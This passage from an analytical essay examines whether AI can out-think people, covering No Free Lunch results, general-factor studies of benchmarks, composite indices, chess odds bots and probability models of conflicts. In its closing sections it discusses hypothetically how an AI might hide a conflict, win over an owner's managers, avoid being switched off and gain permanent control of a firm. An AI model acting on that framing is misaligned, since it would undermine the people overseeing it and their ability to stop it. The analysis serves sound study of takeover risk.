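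Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on held-back data and keeping the best. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that someone who kept the worst method would do just as well across all possible problems.

This result depends on giving every problem equal weight, and Wolpert says he never meant this as a description of the world. Most possible problems are nearly pure noise. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally on a finite set of search problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set contains every problem that results from shuffling the values of one of its members. The sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this. The theorem also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's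 measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that such a weighting concentrates on structured problems without favouring any particular class of them.

Even if the theorem does not apply to real problems, we still need evidence that one system can be good at many things. Wolpert warns that an uneven mixture of problems could just as easily favour a bad method, so somebody has to show that a method suits the problems it will meet. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to do this for neural networks. They took tables of data about such things as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them to look like images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks could learn from the tables even though the data had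 no spatial structure. The researchers also found that even untrained language models favour simple number sequences. If real problems tend to have simple structure and networks tend to find it, one kind of network can succeed in very different fields. This evidence covers only the problems the researchers examined, but the owner relies on the same sort of regularity whenever she orders paint.

Goldfeder and colleagues rightly use the theorem to reject definitions that cover literally anything computable. They add that a system with finite energy will do better at a few tasks if it doesn't spread that energy over endlessly many, and argue from this that specialised AI will win. But even if a specialised program beats a general AI at chess, the general AI may still beat every human. The theorem also gives neither people nor AI an advantage, because it applies to both. Averaged over all possible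 problems, the owner's forecasts are no better than chance either.

### Whether people are general

LeCun goes further and denies that humans have general intelligence. In December 2025 he dismissed the whole idea of general intelligence as "complete BS", in The Decoder's rendering, and Hassabis replied publicly. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, joined in, saying "Demis is right".

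According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk accuse LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean success in every possible environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". In his and Musk's view, the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

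LeCun and his co-authors reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Under real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess for a human, but programs that play far better than him are not very difficult to write, and the paper argues that humans as a whole are bad at chess. Evolution fitted people to survive in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy to us and is hard for machines. In a later clarification, quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*, LeCun said he objects to using "general" to mean "human-level".

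Much of this dispute is about how much time and memory to allow. Hassabis's version is defensible, but it cannot support the claim that an AI has more general intelligence than a person. If generality means being able to learn anything with unlimited resources, then two systems that have it are equally general. One could outsmart the other only if it could do more in a limited time with the memory it has.

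LeCun's version is less reassuring than it may seem. If people are specialists, we may be poor at many useful tasks, and machines could easily overtake us at those, as they did at chess. But dealing with other people has long mattered to human survival, so we may be specialised for bargaining, persuading and spotting cheats. If so, it would be harder for machines to surpass us in the skills most relevant to outsmarting someone than it was in chess, though they might still do so.

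### The case against a single scale

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, the results might not produce a ranking. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on The Technium that predates today's language models. He writes that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus, but science has no such ranking. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but are less intelligent in other ways.

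Kelly also argues that trade-offs prevent anything, natural or man-made, from being the best in every respect. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo human bodies at running and lifting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that mental abilities can conflict. Young children's minds are changing so fast that they learn quickly and flexibly, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning.

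These trade-offs limit what a system can do with given resources, but a system with more resources could still be better at both things. An AI can also combine parts that work differently. For example, one copy could explore while another plans, and an agent that plays chess badly can run a chess program. So trade-offs are a reason to expect uneven abilities, but they don't prove that some ability will always stay below human level.

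Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a single score for general intelligence depends on how different abilities are weighted. To produce one, someone has to divide mental work into types, decide how much each type matters and combine the scores. One model might give a system 3.56, and another, about as plausible, might give it a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that seeing in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles draw on one underlying ability. A single number loses less information if abilities rise and fall together in practice, and test scores are needed to find out whether they do in AI.

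Chilson and Schwitzgebel use "strange intelligence" to mean more than a mixture of high and low scores. Because such an intelligence works by methods unlike ours, it may also combine superhuman insight with odd errors within one field. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Some critics take such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence. They also cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to image features that people cannot see.

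A single absurd mistake or brilliant result is therefore poor evidence of whether an AI could outsmart anyone. If an AI miscounts the tins in a photograph, the owner can't safely conclude that it would also negotiate badly. The same guess about a human employee would more often be right.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest giving up the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, which they define at first as average performance over a range of tasks, each with a stated probability. These probabilities are weights, so somebody still has to choose them, but at least everyone can see the choice. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems may have the same average although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest, so they also measure how success is spread over easy and hard tasks.

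### Weights and dominance

To see when the choice of weights matters, suppose an uneven AI, an all-round AI and a person take tests in mathematics, perception and negotiation, each marked out of 100. One examiner weights the tests 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Another cares more about perception and weights them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Mathematics | Perception | Negotiation | Total with more weight on mathematics | Total with more weight on perception |
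|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven AI | 90 | 40 | 70 | 74 | 59 |
| Person | 50 | 95 | 70 | 65 | 78.5 |
| All-round AI | 96 | 96 | 75 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The examiners are looking at the same scores, but they disagree about whether the uneven AI or the person is more intelligent. The AI leads by 40 points in mathematics and trails by 55 in perception, so it comes out ahead only if mathematics counts more than 1.375 times as much as perception, and the scores don't determine what that ratio should be.

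The all-round AI is ahead of the person on every test, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. This is called dominance, and it allows a ranking without a single scale. The newsletter AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes the same point with a parody about size. Size can mean height, volume or weight, yet it would be silly to deny that machines can be larger than people. The comparison works for a container ship, which is larger on all three measures, but is less convincing for a flagpole, which is taller than a person and much thinner.

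Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think much less than dominance is enough to rank one mind above another. On the book's website, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* grants that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer to which is smarter. But if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand things, it "starts to seem a little silly" to insist that they are equal.

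The example partly supports them. Suppose the all-round AI scored 94 for perception instead of 96, one point below the person. It would no longer dominate, but the person would rank higher only if the weight on perception exceeded 46 times the weight on mathematics plus 5 times the weight on negotiation. Hardly anyone would choose such weights. When one candidate has many advantages and one small weakness, nearly all reasonable examiners agree that it ranks higher.

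But the length of the list depends on how people count skills. A pocket calculator beats the shop owner at multiplication, which could count as one skill or, if each multiplication is listed separately, as two million. Counting each skill as one item is a choice of weights, and anyone can change the result by splitting some skills into many items and leaving others whole. The list has to contain skills that differ from one another and matter to the outcome.

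One weak skill can also decide a conflict. Suppose the owner and the uneven AI disagree about selling the investments. If they argue only about the AI's forecasts, its 90 in mathematics counts and its 40 in perception hardly matters. But if the owner walks through her shops and sees shelves of unsold paint that the forecasts ignore, perception decides the dispute. An average lets strengths elsewhere make up for a weakness, but an opponent who finds the weakness, whether a person or an AI, can exploit it.

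Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument that doesn't depend on counting. They say that AI need only surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on the book's website, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity but says that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, a comparison like Bostrom's with gorillas. AGI Friday concedes that adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but says that at some point this stops mattering. Humans gained control over another species without being better at everything.

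This removes the need for a single scale, but anyone who relies on the comparison with chimpanzees must now say which skills would decide a conflict between people and AI, and show that the AI is ahead on those. Calling the AI "general" doesn't show that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the weighting of skills arbitrary in the abstract, but a particular conflict determines which skills matter. For example, a dispute about selling investments would give weight to financial forecasting and none to composing music.

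The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, replying to AGI Friday, doubts that the weaknesses will ever disappear. He expects any AI, however skilled, to do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the AI itself. He thinks it may learn to avoid its weak areas, as people switch on a light before entering a dark room, but an AI attempting something very big will run into trouble with tasks it does badly. In his view, the danger to humanity remains but looks weirder than the usual picture of a machine that solves every problem smoothly.

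Dominance supports the claim that an AI can have more general intelligence than a person only when several conditions hold, one of which is that the list of abilities is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment will reward one of them forever after and give the other nothing. Dominance can therefore support a claim about the tasks that matter in running a firm, but not a claim about every task.

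The scores must also be accurate enough to trust. The all-round AI leads by a single point in perception, and a slightly harder test might reverse that lead. The AI must also be compared with the opponent it would actually face. It dominates the owner, but if she brings in a negotiator who scores 85, it no longer dominates the two of them together. No public model yet dominates even an ordinary adult across mental tasks.

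How soon an AI might be ahead on every ability that matters depends on whether its abilities develop together. Suppose that twenty abilities matter in a conflict over the shops, and that a future AI has a 90 per cent chance of being ahead of the owner on each. If the twenty are independent, its chance of being ahead on all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If they are strongly correlated, the chance could be close to 90 per cent.

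## Reading test scores to see whether AI abilities rise together

Test scores provide some evidence of whether the abilities of AI systems rise together. Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. Separately designed sets of tests also give almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95.

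Researchers now apply Spearman's method to AI, using models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers.

### Extracting a general factor by hand

Suppose four AI models take a mathematics test and a coding test, each marked out of 100. The average on each test is 50, and the table shows how far each model's scores are from that average.

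| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Distance from average, mathematics | Distance from average, coding | Sum of distances | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −30 | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −10 | −30 | −40 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 60 | +10 | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 80 | +30 | +30 | +60 | 0 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding up the results gives 300 + 300 + 100 + 900 = 1,600. If each model had scored the same on both tests, the total would have been 2,000, so the correlation is 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8.

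The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. Both tests have the same spread, so equal weights work best, and we can start by adding each model's two distances. The squares of these sums total 7,200. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so we halve this total to 3,600. The variation to explain is the total of the squared distances, which is 2,000 for each test and 4,000 altogether. One number per model therefore captures 3,600 / 4,000, or 90 per cent, of the variation. The differences between the two tests make up the other 10 per cent.

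With more tests, researchers first rescale the scores so that every test contributes one unit of variation. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component captures 1 + (K − 1)r of the K units, so its share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For the two tests above, this gives (1 + 0.8) / 2, or 90 per cent again. Five tests that all correlate at 0.875 also give 90 per cent, because 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5, and 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

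In real data, some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others, and a computer finds the best weights, but the formula usually comes close if r is the average correlation. The formula also shows why a percentage means little without the number of tests. The first component would account for 50 per cent of the variance in two unrelated tests, but only 20 per cent in five unrelated tests.

### The general factor in AI models

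In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an analysis of 591 language models' scores on twelve tests. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement, meaning something like a student's accumulated knowledge, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

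Later studies found that one factor accounts for a larger share of the variation in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a share of 75 per cent. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers 83 models in six areas of creative work, found 81.5 per cent.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. For those 19, the first component captured 90 per cent of the variation in scores. He then left out the science test and analysed models from different periods separately.

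| Study | AI models | Tests | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative areas | 81.5% |
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

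The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop from 92 to 64 per cent. He suggests that laboratories first all relied on bigger models and more data, then began to specialise in areas such as long chains of reasoning and tool use. But the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models. Their scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer accepts that nobody can test the statistical significance of a result from so few models. The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 per cent, has slightly better support because he found a similar one on five tests, but it also compares groups of only seven or eight models.

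Not every study finds a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's result with a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which ought to cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to develop suitable tests for people, and AI may need different ones.

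Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, a set of picture puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a set of benchmarks made up mostly of text questions could easily produce a strong general factor and miss a skill like this one.

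### Why one factor need not be one ability

Suppose the owner of the hardware shops compares her branches by their sales of paint, timber and screws. Branches in large towns sell more of everything, so the three sets of figures correlate strongly and the first component captures nearly all the variation. That component is a useful index of how busy a branch is, but it mostly reflects the size of the town, not a general selling ability. It would be a poor guide to sales of snow shovels, which depend on the weather.

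Krakauer makes the same distinction for intelligence, between psychometric *g*, a statistical index that summarises a set of scores, and psychological *g*, which would be a real capacity that makes people good or bad at many things. The index can exist without the capacity. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, suggested that every test draws on many small abilities. Any two tests share some of these, so their scores correlate even if no ability is common to all the tests.

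With AI models, release date can have the same effect as town size. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will rise together if the models span several years. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation on each of his five tests. When he removed this trend by comparing each model with what its date would predict, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the trend inflated the factor but did not account for most of it.

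Model size may explain part of what is left. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model. Language models also learn from much the same internet text, which could make their strengths similar. And laboratories work to improve on all the benchmarks they know their customers will look at, whereas few people spend years preparing for every part of an intelligence test.

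*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do that work because customers want all of them. The difference matters a great deal to the shop owner, because in the deep world an AI that gets better at mathematics should also get better at negotiation, even if nobody meant it to, while in the contingent world somebody has to train it to negotiate.

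Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the first component captured about half the variation, and a second, much smaller one had borderline statistical significance. Models at one end of this second component were good at carrying out tasks with a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. If improvement in one area spread freely to all the others, that concentration should have had less effect on the pattern of scores.

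Part of Krakauer's other argument for separate abilities is weak. After removing the general factor from his five tests, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He took this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But subtracting a general factor produces negative correlations automatically. In the example of the four models, only the difference between the two scores remains after the sum is removed, so a model that does better at mathematics than its total would predict must do worse at coding than its total would predict. For five equally correlated tests, the average would be −0.25 even without a trade-off, which is very close to Krakauer's result.

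The way the tests grouped together is better evidence for narrower abilities beneath the general factor. With that factor subtracted, competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). Subtracting a single factor from equally correlated tests would not create such pairs. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample has only 19 models.

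### From a score to an ability

Even a single benchmark score may not reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement does this. Kearns borrows the idea from psychology, where researchers often study things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. A model may do well on a mathematics benchmark because it can do mathematics, or because the questions and answers were in its training data. The answer key may also contain mistakes. In some studies, models' scores shifted drastically when researchers changed only the names in an arithmetic problem or reworded a question.

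Kearns points out that people who use AI care about its abilities rather than the benchmarks, and that combining many flawed benchmarks can give a better estimate of those abilities than any one of them. Combining benchmarks works well for independent errors, such as a few wrong answers in each answer key, but doesn't reduce errors that all the benchmarks share. For example, if every test uses tidy written questions, even a hundred tests will overestimate how well a model copes with a stockroom full of mislabelled boxes.

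Kearns also tried to separate ability from size. In his statistical model, an AI model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. When he fitted this to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The abilities he estimated also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than those from an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. So part of what looks like a single ability may be several abilities that all improve as models get bigger.

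### What a composite score reports

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a prominent attempt to put AI models on a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has taken all of them, so Epoch uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

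- C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α, the Greek letter alpha, is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level much more sharply, but is less useful for comparing models far above or below it. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores.

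Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. The numbers mean nothing on their own, and the gaps between them depend on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

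The index also has margins of error. Epoch AI puts two models from the first half of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, at 162.5 and 161.7. Their 90 per cent ranges, about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, overlap almost completely, so the index gives no good reason to rank one above the other.

A high value shows that a model does well, compared with other models, on the kinds of benchmark Epoch includes. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can aim for high scores on particular benchmarks. Two AI models fix the scale and the index includes no people, so a value of 160 does not show whether a model is more or less capable than the shop owner.

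### What a composite score hides

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures that average scores hide. It uses simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related ones, and 18 models tried each question six times.

On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

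Models that differ little on a single try can differ much more in consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 per cent on a single try and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4 per cent, but on the stricter measure of consistency they scored 92.4 and 73.7 per cent. Refusals to answer explain a little of the gap, but Fable 5.2 would still reach only 76.9 per cent if every refusal and technical failure counted as correct. Epoch's index uses one score for each model on each benchmark, so two models with the same value could differ just as widely in consistency.

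When one correct answer in four tries was enough, GPT-6.2 Astra's score rose only from 97.8 to 97.9 per cent, so it got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. Other models' errors were less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

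About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks.

These results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people tried the original question in each group once, without tools, and on average got 91 per cent right, which is less than the top models scored on a single try. The selection also favoured the people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people had solved it and at least one of a group of earlier models had got it wrong. Nobody measured how often a person would get sixteen out of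 sixteen.

The exam does show that people and AI models find different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' weakest areas. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64. This is a problem for adding people to a scale like Epoch's, because the formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty for every test-taker.

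### Judging an untested decision

Suppose the owner wants an AI to decide which supplier to drop, and no benchmark tests that kind of decision. She can infer more from a high composite score if the score correlates strongly with skill at choosing suppliers. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

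If abilities follow a bell curve, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the composite is in about the top 2 per cent. If the correlation is 0.68, that model has roughly a 97 per cent chance of being better than the average model at choosing suppliers. If the correlation is only 0.09, as it was for the picture puzzles, the chance is about 57 per cent. She can't tell from the composite score which figure is closer to the truth. She has more reason to expect a high correlation if the decision depends on written records and calculation, as most benchmarks do, than if it depends on inspecting deliveries or knowing which supplier will help in an emergency.

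Even a correlation of 0.68 is probably too high for the owner's purposes. Epoch points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. The owner is choosing among models on sale today, and different benchmarks may rank those in different orders.

Abilities can rise together across AI models while one ability stays below the human level in every model, so a model with a better chance of beating other models doesn't necessarily have a better chance of beating her. A strong general factor therefore doesn't justify assuming that an AI ahead of her on nineteen abilities is also ahead on the twentieth.

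She would learn more by giving the AI the records and photographs from her past supplier decisions, several times each and with small details changed, and comparing its choices with how those suppliers turned out. That would test its judgement and consistency, but not whether it could get its way if she disagreed.

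## Comparing AI and people in contests, in games and outside them

The third of the eight claims is that a highly capable AI gets its way against people who want something different, even if they work as a team or have AI of their own. Benchmarks provide little evidence for this because they involve no opponent. Contests provide more, but their results depend on the task, the comparison group and the resources each side has.

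Suppose the owner of the hardware shops and an AI each bargain with the same paint supplier, and the AI gets the lower price. The owner might have done better if the task had been to keep the supplier's goodwill through a shortage, or if her accountant had helped her. She might also have done better with a week to study the supplier's accounts, which the AI read in seconds.

Whether equal resources make the comparison fair depends on what we want to find out. We should give the owner that week if the question is whether the AI reasons better than she does. To find out which of them would win a real dispute, we should let the AI keep its speed and let her keep her bank, her lawyer and the off switch.

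### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers an unusually exact way to measure how far an advantage in resources makes up for a lack of skill. The stronger player can give odds, which means starting without some pieces. At knight odds, the missing piece is one knight.

Skill has a number too. The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the gap between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

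D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, each player's expected score is 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A handicap breaks even when it lowers the stronger player's expected score to 0.5.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal tried this on the program Stockfish 14. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With all the pieces on the board, the rating formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million.

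| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won about 90 per cent of ten games |
| Two bishops | Won about half of a few games |
| Rook | Won about 2 per cent of some fifty games |
| Knight | Lost every one of a few games |

He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, he started the queen games with 39 points against 30. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, so his lead had grown from 30 to 50 per cent and fewer pieces were left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because a rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference.

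titotal concluded that some advantage in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. He also suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, by choosing traps that an amateur would find difficult.

Developers have since built an AI that does this. Ordinary chess engines assume that the opponent will find the best reply. When such an engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for choosing the move most likely to confuse a person. The odds bots of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero trained against networks that imitate human players, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. They learned to keep the board complicated and wait for human errors.

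A person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, with a rating of about 2400, to break even against a Leela bot that has no queen in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. That is about 1,300 points above the rating of titotal, who won nearly all his games against Stockfish with the same advantage. The short time limit may explain part of the gap, but titotal's results plainly depended on Stockfish having no model of how people make mistakes.

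People do better against Leela with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event on 29 November 2025 in which nineteen strong players faced the bots for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, in up to twelve games at once on a home computer. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, which the Elo formula predicts for a player rated 155 points above its opponents. The players' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed at about 2321 without a rook.

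Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious human error made the game close, then won after the human made further small errors.

| Missing from Leela's side | Estimated human rating needed to break even, in slow games | Games in Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|
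| Knight | about 2600 | 2 |
| Rook | about 2400 | 31 |
| Two knights | about 2000 | 5 |

The estimate of 2600 for a knight is the least certain because it relies mainly on the team's earlier experience, although Leela won both of those games, one of them against the highest-rated player present. In Leela Chess Zero's evaluation, if one particular pawn is worth 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. The traditional values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 fit its evaluation only at the end of the game.

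Time to think mattered more than the difference between a knight and a rook. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, Leela performed at about 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. The break-even ratings for a knight and a rook differ by only about 200. These comparisons are rough, because the two groups of players were very different and many in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. They still suggest that anyone facing a cleverer opponent would benefit from more time.

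*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* uses a much larger collection of online games, but its author thinks the figures overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and play on. Players also tend to copy Leela's speed. The author guessed that these effects inflated Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

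People can still beat the bots if the handicap is large enough. One commenter, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it had no bishops or knights. With so few pieces left, the commenter could check every possible reply. So titotal's general point still holds, but the advantage a person needs depends heavily on how well the AI predicts human mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve by studying an individual's past games. An AI that had read five years of the shop owner's emails could do something similar.

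An advantage also helps people only if they know how to use it. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. In a dispute over the firm's investments, the owner's legal right to overrule the AI does little for her if she doesn't know which account holds the money.

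Real conflicts differ from chess in ways that could help either side. Both chess players know that they are playing, see the whole board and follow fixed rules. Outside chess, an AI might conceal that there is any conflict, or win over the owner's managers. titotal lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that would help the more intelligent side. But the owner can also do things that no chess player can, such as calling the bank partway through or switching the AI off. The AI might also get only one attempt at taking over a firm, whereas Leela's odds bots have played more than a million games against people. Nobody knows what advantage in such a conflict would be equivalent to a queen in chess.

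### Small advantages over many contests

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that an AI could take all power from people if its decisions were only slightly but consistently better than those of any combination of people opposing it. Its small gains would add up over time.

Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose the AI has a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest, and whoever wins the most contests wins overall. The AI's chance of winning overall is about 84 per cent over 101 contests and about 99.9 per cent over 1,001, because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

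This works only if the contests are independent and have equal stakes. Suppose 55 per cent of owners have a weakness that the AI can always exploit, and the other 45 per cent do not. The AI still wins 55 per cent of all contests, but it beats any one owner either every time or never, so its chance of winning the majority stays at 55 per cent however many contests there are.

Unequal stakes matter even more. Suppose the AI has a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest. If it has to win ten in a row because the owner will switch it off after a single defeat, its chance is 0.55^10, or about 0.25 per cent. If a single victory in ten would give it permanent control, its chance is 1 − 0.45^10, or about 99.97 per cent. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, so its prospects depend almost entirely on what happens to each side after a defeat.

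Starting resources can also outweigh a small advantage. Suppose that each side stakes one unit of money on every contest, and they continue until one of them has nothing left. If the AI starts with a units and the owner with b, its chance of taking everything is:

(1 − r^a) / (1 − r^(a + b)), where r = 0.45 / 0.55

If both start with ten units, the AI has an 88 per cent chance of winning. If it starts with one unit and she starts with a hundred, its chance is 18 per cent, because it will probably go broke before its advantage can add up. With five units its chance would be 63 per cent, so an AI that gets through the first few rounds becomes much harder to beat.

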